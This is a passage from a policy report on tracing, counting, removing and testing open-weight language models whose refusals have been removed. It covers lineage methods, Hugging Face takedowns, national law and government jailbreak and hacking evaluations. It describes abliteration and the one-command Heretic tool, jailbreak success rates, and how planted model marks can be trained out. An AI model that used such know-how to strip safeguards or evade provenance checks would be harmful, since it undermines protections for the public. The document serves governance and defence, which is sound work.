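The scores described so far are the same whichever model comes first in the comparison, so they can't show which model was derived from the other. Upload dates often can, but a file on a seized computer may have no reliable date. *Witness Overlap* (Li, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) infers the order using a third model from the same family, which it calls a witness.

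The models can be pictured as points on a map, with the parent at the centre, one child a kilometre to the east, and another child, the witness, a kilometre to the north. From the parent, the directions to the two children are at right angles, so the cosine between them is 0. From the eastern child, the parent is to the west and the witness to the north-west, so the directions are 45 degrees apart and the cosine is 0.71. Li and colleagues calculate this cosine from each of the two models whose relationship is in question and identify the one with the lower cosine as the parent.

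Real models have far more dimensions than a map, but separate fine-tuning runs usually move the weights in almost unrelated directions, so the same pattern appears. Let ρ be the cosine between the child's changes and the witness's, and let λ be the size of the child's changes divided by the size of the witness's. The cosine is ρ from the parent and

(λ − ρ) / √(λ² + 1 − 2λρ)

from the child. The method gives the right order if ρ < λ/2.

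Li and colleagues tested this method on 176 language models in 16 families. Each family had one original model. The other 160 models were descendants, of which 130 were fine-tuned and 30 had further alignment training, which adjusts a model towards preferred answers. With one witness, the method put parent and child in the right order 95.3 percent of the time (96.2 percent for the fine-tuned models and 91.4 percent for those with alignment training). Two earlier methods were right 77 and 74 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

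The method failed in 73 of 1,542 decisions, 34 of them in the family of one very small model, SmolLM2-135M. In some failures the child had barely changed, and in the most extreme case the witness had changed about 114,000 times as much. In others, the child and witness had changed in nearly the same direction, as happened with three versions of a small Qwen model. Averaging over every available witness raised the accuracy to 99.4 percent, and a variant that compares only the main directions of change made no errors with the same averaging.

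Removing a model's refusals could cause both kinds of failure. It may take very little training, and two people who follow the same recipe may change the weights in similar ways. Li and colleagues do not report separate results for models with their refusals removed.

Li and colleagues had more difficulty telling a parent and child from two siblings, with a balanced accuracy of 82.4 percent. An investigator might therefore wrongly conclude that one programmer's model came from another's when both had started from the same original. The method also needs a roughly correct list of the family's members and at least one witness. The original models in the tested families had at most about 8 billion weights, and the researchers did not test deliberate tampering. They took the true relationships from descriptions on Hugging Face, some of which may be wrong.

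### Answers and planted marks

An investigator who can't get the weights can still query the model. The simplest method is to give the derivative and the suspected original the same prompts and compare their answers. *SetPrint* (2026) also compares how each model's answers change when a prompt is reworded.

Li and colleagues used their own collection to test an earlier query-only method by Nikolic, Baluta and Saxena. The method recognised 146 of 160 true descendants and wrongly matched one of 2,400 unrelated pairs. Other methods are less accurate. *TokenPrint* (2026) would score a pair from the same lineage higher than a pair from different lineages about 86 percent of the time.

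Two models can give similar answers without sharing weights, because distillation trains one model to answer more like another. A closely related model may also answer quite differently if the service running it puts hidden instructions before each question.

A developer can make recognition easier by planting a mark before release. Typically it trains the model to give preset replies to a few secret prompts. If an unrelated model had a one-in-a-thousand chance of giving each reply, it would have a one-in-10¹⁵ chance of giving five correct ones. But fine-tuning can erase such marks. *From Bits to Beliefs* (2026) proposes spreading the mark over a pattern of ordinary answers, so that recognition doesn't depend on a few prompts.

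If a developer reveals the secret prompts in a dispute, other people can use them to train the mark out of a derivative or into an unrelated model. The developer could guard against false accusations based on a planted mark by depositing a sealed record of the prompts before release. Harack and colleagues describe cryptographic methods for committing to information without disclosing it. A firm that must answer for its derivatives has little reason to make them recognisable, so the state would probably have to require the mark. Nobody can add a mark to copies that people have already downloaded.

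### Two disputed models

In July 2025 an anonymous group called HonestAGI accused Huawei of building its Pangu Pro MoE model from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. The group compared how the spread of certain weights varied from layer to layer in the two models and found a correlation of 0.927. Unrelated models usually scored between 0.3 and 0.7, according to Bin Adil and Aamir. Huawei's laboratory said it had developed and trained the model independently (Reuters, *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's*, 2025). The analysis then disappeared from GitHub, and no neutral party repeated it during the dispute. The correlation is suspicious, but it comes from one measure that the accuser chose.

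In January 2026, a dispute in South Korea over the origin of an AI model ended within three days. The head of a start-up claimed that Upstage's Solar Open 100B was derived from the Chinese model GLM-4.5-Air. Upstage had made Solar for a government-backed project that required teams to train their models from scratch. The accuser cited a 96.8 percent similarity between some of the two models' LayerNorm weights, which rescale numbers inside a model. Upstage disclosed its training record at a public session streamed on YouTube, and the accuser apologised the next day, according to Asia Business Daily's *Upstage AI Plagiarism Controversy Settled*.

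Upstage argued that LayerNorm weights look alike in any two models. For example, the lists (1.0, 1.2, 0.9) and (1.1, 0.9, 1.0) rise and fall differently, yet their cosine similarity is 0.98 because all the numbers are positive and close to 1. A similarity score therefore means little until somebody has measured how unrelated models score. Upstage could also use its training record to answer the copying claim. A company without one would have found it much harder to prove that it hadn't copied.

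### False matches on a large hub

Even a test with a very low error rate can return mostly false matches when inspectors search a whole hub. Suppose they compare one original with all 2.96 million models on Hugging Face, using a test that wrongly matches one unrelated model in 2,400 and finds 91.25 percent of true descendants. They would get about 1,230 false matches. If the original had 500 derivatives, they would find 456 of them, so only about 27 percent of the matches would be correct. The true rate of false matches could easily be several times higher or lower, because one error in 2,400 is too few to estimate it precisely.

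A match from such a search should therefore lead to a second, different kind of test, preferably on the weights. This is feasible because, at two minutes per model, 100 computers could run Bin Adil and Aamir's tool on the entire hub in about six weeks, although the tool doesn't support every file format.

*Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026) addresses the error rate with a method that returns a shortlist of models instead of a single parent. The shortlist should contain every related model, with a confidence level chosen in advance. It suits an investigation better than a trial because it may also include unrelated models.

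### Registries and attested chips

Harack and colleagues describe a model registry, a database that would store each model's fingerprint, its creator, its test results, and the computing used to make it and any earlier models it was built from. Investigators would then have dated reference copies, or at least fingerprints, to compare with an unknown file, and a list of candidate parents for a suspected merge. The registry would still depend on someone entering each derivative, and a programmer who leaves Hugging Face's parent tag blank is unlikely to register the model.

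Fingerprint attestation would show which model a chip is running. An inspector would send the chip an unpredictable problem that it can solve in time only if the declared model is already in memory. Harack and colleagues suggest a time limit of about 50 milliseconds, whereas loading a different model would take seconds. A neutral data centre with its own copy of the model would check the answers later. Nobody has yet designed a suitable problem. A related proposal would have each chip keep a log of every model loaded into it.

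Attestation could confirm that a hosting company runs the registered version of a model, but it wouldn't show which model an altered version came from. If the fingerprint is a hash, a fine-tuned copy appears as an unknown model. A looser statistical fingerprint might match the copy to its original, but could then fail to distinguish a model that refuses to help with weapons from one that doesn't. Neither fingerprint would help inspectors identify a model on a private computer they can't reach.

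### What state D could prove

In the four-state example, suppose police in D seize the user's computer and find the model. Investigators first compare its hash with those of the files that the hub in C hosted. A match proves that the user had an exact copy of what the programmer in B uploaded. If the user had instead added B's adapter to an unmodified original, the large model file would match A's release exactly.

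If the user has altered the file, the investigators compare its weights with those of A's model. Unless somebody has heavily retrained or disguised the file, they can show beyond reasonable doubt that the two are related. By comparing several other derivatives as well, they can probably show that A's model came first. They would be less sure whether the user's file descends from B's version or from another programmer's.

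If the police recover only the conversations, D's case is much weaker. The investigators can't compare weights, and *SetPrint* notes that identifying a model from its text alone remains difficult.

Proof of ancestry doesn't establish who made the model dangerous. D's investigators would have to remove the refusals from A's original and ask it the same questions. If it helps as competently with the bacterium, the knowledge was already there when A's firm published the weights, and B's programmer removed only the refusals. If it doesn't, somebody probably added the knowledge later, although the investigators may have done a poor job of removing the refusals.

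Even the first result wouldn't establish that A broke its promise. That depends on whether the law held A's firm responsible for foreseeable changes to its model and on what the firm tested before release, and the weights contain no record of either. The lineage could also implicate people who did nothing to make the model dangerous. If a hospital had fine-tuned A's model on clinical notes and the programmer in B had started from that version, the hospital would appear in the lineage.

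A proven lineage is useful even when nobody is to blame. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) cites evidence that prompts written to defeat a parent model's safeguards work better on its descendants than prompts written for unrelated models. If D finds such a prompt for A's model, it can use the family tree to decide whom to warn.

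## Hosting platforms as places to enforce a prohibition

If D's investigators trace the user's file to the hub in C, they have found the party that can most easily stop others from downloading it. How much a government gains by ordering a deletion depends on how many other copies exist and who holds them.

### Counting refusal-removed models

For *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), Garcia, May and colleagues at the security company 10a Labs searched Hugging Face for terms such as "uncensored" in English, Chinese and Japanese, and went through everything that 15 prolific accounts had published. They found 17,727 candidate repositories dating from January 2024 to early March 2026. OpenAI's GPT-5 rejected 5,367 of these and linked the other 12,360 to the removal of safeguards. The 12,360 comprised 3,471 original refusal-removed models, 8,164 compressed copies, 547 merges and 178 datasets.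 Nobody checked GPT-5's decisions by hand or estimated how many models the search had missed.

A keyword search can't find a model whose uploader avoids the keywords. In *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) tried to get round this by linking models to their declared parent models and training data. A model trained on a collection of harmful answers probably complies with harmful requests, even if its description doesn't mention this. A program trained on these links identified 11,598 "uncensored" models among the 17,104 the researchers had collected by July 2025.

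On examples with known labels, the program was right about 99 percent of the time, compared with 74 percent for keyword matching. But the labels came largely from the models' own descriptions, so the accuracy figure partly measures how well the program predicts what an uploader would write. In a smaller but more convincing test, the researchers ran 84 of the models and judged all of them to be uncensored. These models answered 69 percent of harmful requests on average, compared with 23 percent for a group of models with safeguards.

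The total of 11,598 still overstates the number of models stripped of safeguards, because it includes some that never had any. The most downloaded, Mistral-7B-v0.1, is a base model that its developer published without refusal training. About three-quarters of the total are compressed copies.

Journalists have counted models on Hugging Face by their tags. Many of the tags refer to abliteration, a technique that finds the internal pattern behind a model's refusals and edits the weights to suppress it. Hugging Face listed over 6,000 abliterated models in May 2026, up from about 600 in 2024, according to WYSU's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026). *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reported more than 6,500 models in July with at least one of the tags "abliterated", "uncensored" or "heretic".

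| Count | Period | What it includes | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | to July 2025 | Compressed copies, merges and some models that never refused | 11,598 |
| Garcia and colleagues | January 2024 to March 2026 | Originals, compressed copies, merges and datasets | 12,360 |
| Garcia and colleagues | January 2024 to March 2026 | Originals only | 3,471 |
| WYSU | May 2026 | Models listed as abliterated | over 6,000 |
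| Stokel-Walker | July 2026 | Models with any of three tags | over 6,500 |

The third tag comes from Heretic, a free program released in late 2025 that can abliterate a model with one or two commands and can finish in minutes. Garcia and colleagues found that people published about 89 original refusal-removed models per month before Heretic appeared and about 338 per month afterwards.

None of these figures counts models that help with weapons. Lin and colleagues sorted the models by their uploaders' stated purpose and found 3,446 for sexual or similar role-play and 413 for offensive cybersecurity. They had no category for biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. A state that treated every refusal-removed model as a breach would mostly be acting against models made for role-play. Many of the models are also small. In the collection by Garcia and colleagues, 41 percent had between 3 and 8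 billion weights, a size that runs on a laptop.

### Why a model outlasts its uploader

Garcia and colleagues distinguish between people who remove refusals from models and people who repackage the results. At least 1,055 accounts produced original refusal-removed models, and 61 percent of these accounts published only one. Repackaging is more concentrated, with three accounts making 52 percent of the compressed copies. The largest of the three runs a public request system in which people have opened about 3,000 discussions.

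On average, each original has 2.4 compressed copies. One producer's 192 originals have about 1,800 compressed copies, nearly all posted under other people's names. If Hugging Face closed that producer's account, it would delete about a tenth of the files and leave nearly all the compressed copies, which are the easiest versions to run. Garcia and colleagues conclude that removing producers hardly reduces supply, and that action against a few large repackagers would affect far more of the supply.

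The case for targeting repackagers has two weaknesses. Closing all three accounts would still leave almost 4,000 compressed copies and all the originals, which anyone with the right software could compress again. It would also remove much unrelated material. One of the accounts holds more than 26,000 models, of which the researchers linked only 364 to safeguard removal.

The second-largest of the three accounts disappeared from Hugging Face after Garcia and colleagues had collected their data, along with its models, including 936 compressed copies. They write that those models persist elsewhere, but they don't report how many survived or whether Hugging Face or the owner removed the account.

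The 8,164 copies that Lin and colleagues counted are limited evidence of persistence, because all of them are on Hugging Face. The company could delete an original and its copies on the same day if it looked for them. Copies on other sites are a more serious obstacle, because an order to Hugging Face would not affect them. Lin and colleagues searched five other hubs and found 33 percent of their models on at least one, including 2,473 on OpenCSG and 1,670 on ModelScope, both Chinese.

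### The tools a hub has

A hub can forbid certain models in its terms, which gives it grounds to delete them. It can also gate a model, so that users have to log in and ask for access. On Hugging Face, the uploader normally decides whether to gate a model, and opening an account takes little more than an email address. A gate would therefore need an identity check to deter people who want to misuse the model. An age check would do little, because most people capable of building a weapon are adults.

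Hugging Face already scans uploads for malicious code, but these scans don't show how a model answers questions. To test that, Hugging Face would have to run the model. Lin and colleagues call this impractical because each model takes at least ten minutes to install and the platform had 700,000 language models by June 2024. At ten minutes each, installing them all would take about 117,000 machine-hours, or seven weeks on 100 machines. The tests themselves would take longer, but Hugging Face could start with suspicious uploads. Garcia and colleagues counted about 1,000 new repositories linked to safeguard removal each month in early 2026. Installing a month's worth would take only about 170 machine-hours.

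Once a hub has found a dangerous model, it can use the file's hash to find exact copies and block new uploads of them, but the hash won't match compressed copies. Websites that block known images of child abuse have a similar problem, so they use hashes that tolerate resizing and other small changes. For models, the nearest equivalent is a statistical comparison of weights like Bin Adil and Aamir's, which the hub could run on every upload of a suitable size and design.

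A hub can also make a model harder to find without deleting it. Hugging Face's *Ethics and Society Newsletter #3* lists four possible responses to a model that users flag as high-risk: showing it less prominently, asking the uploader to add a gate or make it private, and disabling access. Only disabling access reliably stops someone who already has the model's address.

The mildest measure is a "Not For All Audiences" tag, which brings up a warning that visitors can click past. Lin and colleagues found it on 16.52 percent of the uncensored models they studied and treated it as a sign that Hugging Face had judged those models to break its rules. But according to the newsletter, users can propose the tag, and it takes effect when the model's author accepts it, so the percentage doesn't show how many models the company has reviewed.

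### Rules and removals so far

Hugging Face's rules are most specific about sexual abuse and terrorism. Uploaders must take steps to minimise the risk that people will use their models to produce child sexual exploitation or pro-terror material, according to the text archived in ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face Content Policy*. The company may delete content and close accounts, and uploaders can appeal. 何 (2026) reports in *Hugging Face遭揭露藏網絡攻擊AI模型 開源安全風險浮現* that the company's policy also forbids models meant to disrupt systems, gain unauthorised access or generate malicious code.

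The summary of Hugging Face's content rules in ConductAtlas' *Restricted Content Categories Including Minor Safety and Privacy* does not mention biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. ConductAtlas notes that the company bans unlawful content and reserves the right to moderate new machine-learning risks case by case, so it could still act against a model that helped with these weapons. But a foreign government would find it hard to hold the company to a rule that gives it so much discretion.

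The clearest removal on grounds close to weapons assistance came in early October 2026, when Hugging Face took down a version of the Chinese model GLM-5.3 that its uploader had advertised for offensive cyber operations. According to 何, the same uploader's other "unrestricted" models stayed up, including a GLM-5.3 derivative said to refuse only 7.5 percent of harmful requests. Another account's GLM-5.3 derivative also remained available, although its description claimed successful tests at producing ransomware and programs that record keystrokes. There seems to be no public record of a hosting platform removing a language model because it could help with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons.

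Hugging Face has also enforced its rules unevenly in other areas. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Removes Singing AI Models of Xi Jinping* found that the company deleted models that imitated Xi Jinping singing but left up similar ones of Joe Biden. In July 2026 the European watchdog AI Forensics examined image tools on the site and found that seven of the nine leading ones would undress a woman when plainly asked. Only 3 percent of tools had any moderation (Stan 2026, *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds*). Hugging Face's policy bans sexual content made without consent. If the company can't enforce that ban on its most popular tools, it would probably do worse at enforcing a rule against weapons assistance without extra staff and testing, because weapons assistance is much harder to recognise.

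ModelScope is subject to China's Cybersecurity Law, which requires online services to stop the spread of illegal content once they discover it. Developers must also submit a model to the Cyberspace Administration of China and pass its content controls before offering it to the public, according to Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models*. The 1,670 uncensored models that Lin and colleagues found on ModelScope suggest that this review doesn't cover every file people upload there. The researchers reported their findings to all six hubs. OpenCSG and WiseModel, another Chinese hub, promised improvements.

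### What a state can order

Australia has shown that a country can influence a hub based elsewhere. Its online safety regulator, eSafety, warned Hugging Face that Australians were using models from the site to create child sexual exploitation material. Hugging Face then changed its terms for all account holders, requiring anyone who uploads a model to reduce this risk. The company must now act when it learns of a breach, and if it doesn't, the regulator can seek penalties of up to A$49.5 million.

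Australian rules for "model distribution platforms" go further than terms of service. Such a platform may have to provide a reporting tool, respond promptly to reports, and maintain systems that deter people from storing or sharing prohibited material, according to eSafety's *Log 200 Document Set* (2026). A state could extend these duties to weapons assistance, but it would have to define which models are prohibited. Unlike an image of child abuse, which is illegal wherever it appears, a model is not illegal simply because it can explain how bacteria grow.

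The EU's Digital Services Act covers hosts that serve Europeans, wherever the hosts are based. A host must let people report illegal content and must give uploaders reasons when it removes their files. It isn't liable for illegal content it doesn't know about, provided it acts quickly once it finds out. National authorities can order the removal of a particular item, but the act bars them from imposing a general duty to monitor what users upload. An EU government could therefore order Hugging Face to delete a named file but could not use the act to make it test every upload for biological knowledge.

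The act also leaves other laws to determine what is illegal. A model isn't illegal in the EU merely because somebody has removed its refusals. A government that wanted to order such deletions would first need a law specifying which models are prohibited. A ban on models advertised for weapons work would be easy to apply, but uploaders could comply by changing the description. A ban on removing refusals would cover thousands of role-play models and the tools of security researchers. A ban on models that exceed an agreed score on a weapons-related test would come closest to the purpose of the promise, but somebody would have to test a model before ordering its removal.

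In the United States, federal law protects hosts from most civil claims over what their users upload, but not from federal criminal law. American courts have treated computer code as speech, so an order to delete weights would probably face a constitutional challenge. Cheung and Wang (2026) write in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* that the United States has no legal tools for regulating published weights.

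In 2025 the Trump administration considered an order that would have let American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for breaches, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). Few hosts could honestly guarantee how somebody else's model will behave, so the order might have amounted to a ban. The Decoder's *Trump administration reportedly builds a slow-motion ban on Chinese AI models* describes other options, including sanctions and security warnings. The release of Kimi K3 in July 2026 revived these efforts, according to Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026). But the administration's framework for testing advanced models states that nothing in it should restrict open models after their release.

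A rule based on Chinese origin would also leave American hosts free to carry most models whose refusals have been removed. Garcia and colleagues traced 57 percent of the modified models they found to Western originals and 38 percent to Chinese ones.

Governments have much more control over closed models than over open-weight ones. On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department told Anthropic to obtain a licence before exporting its Mythos and Fable models or giving any foreigner access, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Anthropic could obey because it controlled who used the models, which no developer can do once other people have downloaded a model.

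Enforcement is harder still because Hugging Face is an American company that distributes many Chinese models. China blocks the site, yet Chinese models accounted for about 41 percent of its downloads over a year. The US government could order Hugging Face to delete a Chinese model, but the developer could keep it on ModelScope. The Chinese government could order the developer to withdraw the model, but has no direct authority over copies that foreigners have put on Hugging Face. To clear both hubs, the two governments would have to agree on a list of files to remove.

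### Whether a ban would work

MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, argues that safety reviews are ineffective unless governments ban the models that fail them. He would enforce the ban through model hubs and cloud companies such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft. He says the ban would push dangerous models underground, where ordinary companies and users wouldn't look for them. He points out that governments outlaw guns and child pornography even though some criminals still obtain both.

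The journalist Tony Peng, whom MacCarthy quotes, considers such bans futile. "Once weights are published, they are shared globally in minutes," Peng says, so a US ban would stop law-abiding American companies and researchers, but bad actors abroad would still download the model. Tom's Hardware's *Trump administration reportedly reviving push to ban Chinese AI models* describes an outright US ban as nearly impossible. Dario Amodei, writing for Anthropic, doesn't consider bans on open weights useful either.

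The data on redistribution support MacCarthy's point about ordinary users. Garcia and colleagues found 1,643 applications on the code-sharing site GitHub that used, recommended or defaulted to refusal-removed models. They judged 25 percent to be explicitly malicious and the rest ambiguous. Of all the applications, 43 percent mentioned Ollama, a program with its own registry that runs models on a personal computer, while 14 percent mentioned direct downloads from Hugging Face. One family of models powered 30 percent of the applications, mainly because Ollama offered it by default. New applications began to multiply in mid-2025, as Ollama matured, rather than that November, when new refusal-removed models surged. Most developers evidently use whatever is convenient, so if the main hubs and registries dropped a model, many of these applications would probably switch to another.

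That evidence is weaker for the people a weapons-assistance commitment is meant to stop, who may be willing to spend days looking for a file. They can pass files directly between their computers using BitTorrent, which needs no central host. For small models, then, MacCarthy is wrong to write that they would have to get the weights from a platform like Hugging Face or run them on a cloud company's servers. In March 2023, about a week after Meta began giving its first Llama weights to approved researchers, somebody posted them as a torrent. Meta had copies removed from hosting platforms, but it couldn't recall the torrent.

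The size of the model affects both arguments. The table assumes that each weight takes 4 bits and that nothing slows the connection.

| Model | Size | Download at 100 megabits a second | Download at 10 gigabits a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion weights | 4 gigabytes | about 5 minutes | about 3 seconds |
| 2.8 trillion weights (Kimi K3) | 1.4 terabytes | about 31 hours | about 19 minutes |

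Peng's download time of "minutes" is accurate for a laptop-sized model and for a company with a very fast connection, but not for someone downloading Kimi K3 at home. Few people will keep and share a file that fills a large disk. To run the model at a useful speed, they would also need at least 18 data-centre chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each, which most would have to rent. Cloud companies could refuse to offer a banned model as a ready-made service, but they would have more trouble detecting one that a customer had installed on rented machines. Customers could also use a provider in another country.

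MacCarthy's ban would therefore work best against the largest models, which are probably also the most useful for weapons work. It would become less useful as smaller models caught up. He concedes that the main difficulty is companies and facilities outside US jurisdiction, and he proposes cooperation with China to address it.

In May 2025, under pressure from payment companies, the image-model sharing site Civitai announced a ban on models that imitate real people. Users organised on the chat service Discord, downloaded the models and put more than 5,000 of them on Hugging Face, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*. Civitai had given uploaders a short notice period, which made this easier. Because the users moved to another mainstream site, the episode is stronger evidence that a ban by one company is ineffective than that a ban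 covering every large host would be.

A ban also has to come early. Hugging Face reported in March 2026 that interest in open models usually peaks almost immediately after release and that engagement lasts about six weeks on average. If officials take three months to test a model and order its removal, most people who wanted it will already have it.

Deleting a copy of a model that has had its refusals removed achieves little while the original stays online, because anyone can download the original and remove its refusals with a tool called Heretic. Heretic's developer, Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, is preparing to keep the tool available if hubs start deleting such copies, according to WYSU. Heretic is hosted on GitHub, whose policy on AI tools prohibits projects designed to create child abuse material, extremist propaganda or sexual images of people without their consent, but doesn't mention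 refusal removal.

Deletion is more valuable when a derivative contains something hard to reproduce. If someone spent $50,000 on text to teach a model dangerous biology, taking the model down quickly might force the next person to spend the same amount. Hubs that can't examine everything would therefore do better to look for added knowledge before they look for missing refusals.

### What hub records would show a foreign inspector

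Suppose the hub in C deletes the modified model after a complaint. C could give the other states the file's hash, the times of the upload, complaint and deletion, a list of the derivatives the hub removed with it, and the number of accounts that had downloaded it. Inspectors from A, B and D could check whether the model's page and the listed derivatives were gone, and search other hubs for the hash. They would need an independent auditor with access to the hub's internal logs to check the times and the number of downloads.

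Such records would support a claim that C acted promptly, but not that nobody still had the model. The logs leave out copies that people obtained through Ollama, a torrent or a friend. An account may also belong to a company that passed the file to hundreds of employees. The logs may also overcount users, because people who download a model may never run it.

The hub should also keep a sealed copy of each model it deletes for safety reasons. Otherwise, if D's investigators seized the user's computer a year later, they would have nothing to compare with the file they found. Someone would have to guard these copies, because together they would be a collection of the most dangerous derivatives.

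Giving foreign officials the names of people who download models would be much more intrusive. A researcher who tests refusal-removed models leaves the same record as a person who wants a weapon. Police forces use such models to simulate terrorist attacks, and security professionals use them to investigate flaws. If 10,000 accounts downloaded a model and one belonged to a terrorist, disclosing the names would expose the other 9,999 users, some of whom might be critics of the government that asked. The terrorist could have used a false name and hidden their location. C could protect most users by sharing only totals with other states and requiring a court order for a particular investigation before the hub identified anyone.

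Strict enforcement could also make the public catalogue less informative. Garcia and colleagues found most of their models because the uploaders had labelled them. If hubs deleted everything labelled "uncensored", many uploaders would keep the models and drop the label. The official count would fall, and inspectors and researchers would have to run the models to find out which ones no longer refused.

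## Outside tests of open-weight models in circulation

Laboratories can run a published model without its developer's permission or knowledge. One in Beijing can download OpenAI's gpt-oss, for example, and one in Washington can download Kimi K3. In June 2026, Kristy Loke and Stephen Casper argued in The Wire China that this makes open-weight models an unusually practical place for the United States and China to begin cooperating on AI.

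### The argument for starting with open models

A government that wants to check a foreign closed model must either trust the developer or build special infrastructure with the other country. Published weights make both unnecessary. Loke and Casper add that both governments want open models to flourish, and that a serious incident would probably turn the public in both countries against such models. They suggest starting with a technical working group that meets regularly. The group could later draft common standards and perhaps agree on abilities that no released model should have.

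Testing an original model does not test its derivatives. Loke and Casper acknowledge that people with small computing budgets can adapt open models for harmful uses, but they don't explain how a common standard would deal with the resulting models.

Testers who have the weights can make derivatives themselves, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss before its release. With a foreign closed model, they can usually only send questions to the developer's service. Published weights could therefore allow much more thorough tests, but the main government tests so far have not used this advantage.

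### What governments have found

CAISI, part of the US government's standards agency NIST, tests open-weight models most regularly. In September 2025 it compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks, or sets of test tasks. When CAISI used a common jailbreak, a way of wording requests to get around a model's refusals, DeepSeek's most secure model responded to 94 percent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models.

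CAISI tested Kimi K2 Thinking two months later and has since tested several newer models. Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* reports a result for DeepSeek V4, and Fasano and colleagues quote one for GLM-5.3. Japan's AI Safety Institute published its own test of GLM-5.3 on October 30, 2026, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

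| Month | Model | Main finding |
|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | Kimi K2 Thinking | Most capable Chinese model at its release, behind leading American ones |
| April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | About eight months behind the best American models |
| July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Similar to GPT-5.2, released about six months earlier |
| July 2026 | Kimi K3 | Well below the newest closed models at hacking |
| September 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Most capable open-weight model at hacking |
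| October 2026 | GLM-5.3 (Japanese test) | More than twice its predecessor's ability to write attack code |

To compare models across many benchmarks, CAISI estimates one ability score θ for each model and one difficulty score δ for each task. It assumes that the model solves the task with probability

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − δ))).

On CAISI's charts, a model that scores 400 points higher in ability has ten times the odds of solving a task. If one model solves a task half the time, a model 400 points higher should solve it about 91 percent of the time. CAISI measures a Chinese model's lag as the time since American models had a similar score.

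CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) gives the fullest account of such a test. CAISI downloaded the weights from Hugging Face and ran them on servers it rented. It used a compressed version because Z.ai seems to offer that version to its customers. It also reproduced two of Z.ai's published scores to check its setup. One benchmark, ExploitBench, measures how far a model gets in turning 41 known flaws in a component of the Chrome browser into attacks. GLM-5.2 scored 21.4 percent, GPT-5.5 scored 40.7 and Claude Mythos Preview scored 57.2.

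GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious hacking requests, even when CAISI used published jailbreaks. But it never refused on ten ExploitBench tasks, which don't state a malicious purpose. It answered sensitive biology questions less often than the other Chinese models CAISI tested, but more often and in more detail than the American ones.

CAISI and Britain's AISI tested Kimi K3 together and published their results on July 23, 2026. Moonshot had said it would release the weights by July 27. The two institutes could run only some of their tests because of how the model was hosted. In ExploitBench, Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious kind of attack, while the best closed models achieved it on an average of 20 of the 41 tasks. In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. Its safeguards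 did not stop it from attempting any of these tasks.

Kimi K3 completed the whole network attack in one of ten attempts. With so few attempts, its true success rate could be between 0.3 and 45 percent. The network also had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so success doesn't mean the model could break into a well-protected company. Irregular, a private security firm, tested its own copy of the weights and reports strong results on short technical tasks in *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*. Those results are compatible with the governments' finding that Kimi K3 trailed the newest closed models.

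According to Loke and Casper, a leading think tank affiliated with the Chinese government also examined 15 leading open coding models in China in 2025 for misuse and other risks. They don't name the think tank or give its results, so their account shows that Chinese institutions are interested in such tests but not whether the think tank's findings would match CAISI's.

### Talking a model round and changing its weights

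Most of these safeguard tests measure whether a tester can jailbreak the model with prompts, which is a different kind of attack from changing its weights to remove its refusals. A jailbreak leaves the weights unchanged, so the user has to get past the refusals in each new conversation. The answers may also be worse. CAISI found that jailbreaks often made GLM-5.2's answers less detailed.

Changing a model's weights takes more effort than a jailbreak but only has to be done once, because the altered copy needs no jailbreak. Only people who have the weights can change them, whereas jailbreaks also work on closed models. Constantin (2026) reports in *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found* that the technology company Cisco got biological-weapons information from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini within five exchanges.

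A jailbreak test is therefore much more informative about a closed model than about a downloaded one. The 94 percent for DeepSeek matters to a company that wants to offer the model to customers and prevent misuse, but it hardly matters to a terrorist with some technical skill, who could use a copy that refuses nothing. The same is true of gpt-oss, one of the four American models in CAISI's comparison. Once somebody has removed both models' refusals, the difference in how often they comply with harmful requests mostly disappears, and their knowledge and skill determine which is more dangerous.

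CAISI calls its safeguard results for GLM-5.2 a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model, and says it tested no versions whose trained refusals had been removed. As a government agency that can run GLM-5.2 at full size, CAISI probably had the resources to make one.

### The terrorism benchmark

Tech Against Terrorism, which works against terrorists' use of technology, included altered models in a pilot benchmark in July 2026. It graded nearly 2,500 answers from 27 models, 23 open-weight and four closed. The requests covered 26 of the 152 kinds of terrorist misuse that the organisation had identified. It made each request once per model, without follow-up questions or jailbreaks.

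Almost a third of the answers gave what Tech Against Terrorism calls meaningful uplift. The models refused outright in 57 percent of cases. In another 15 percent, they warned that the request was dangerous but answered it, so a program that looked only for warnings would have counted these answers as refusals. Compliance ranged from 17 to 42 percent depending on the user's claimed purpose.

Two of the 27 models were versions that outsiders had modified to remove refusals and posted on public hubs. One complied with 89 percent of requests and the other with 100 percent. If every model got the same number of requests, these two raised the overall figure only a little. Even if all their answers had given uplift, more than a quarter of the answers from the other 25 models would still have given uplift.

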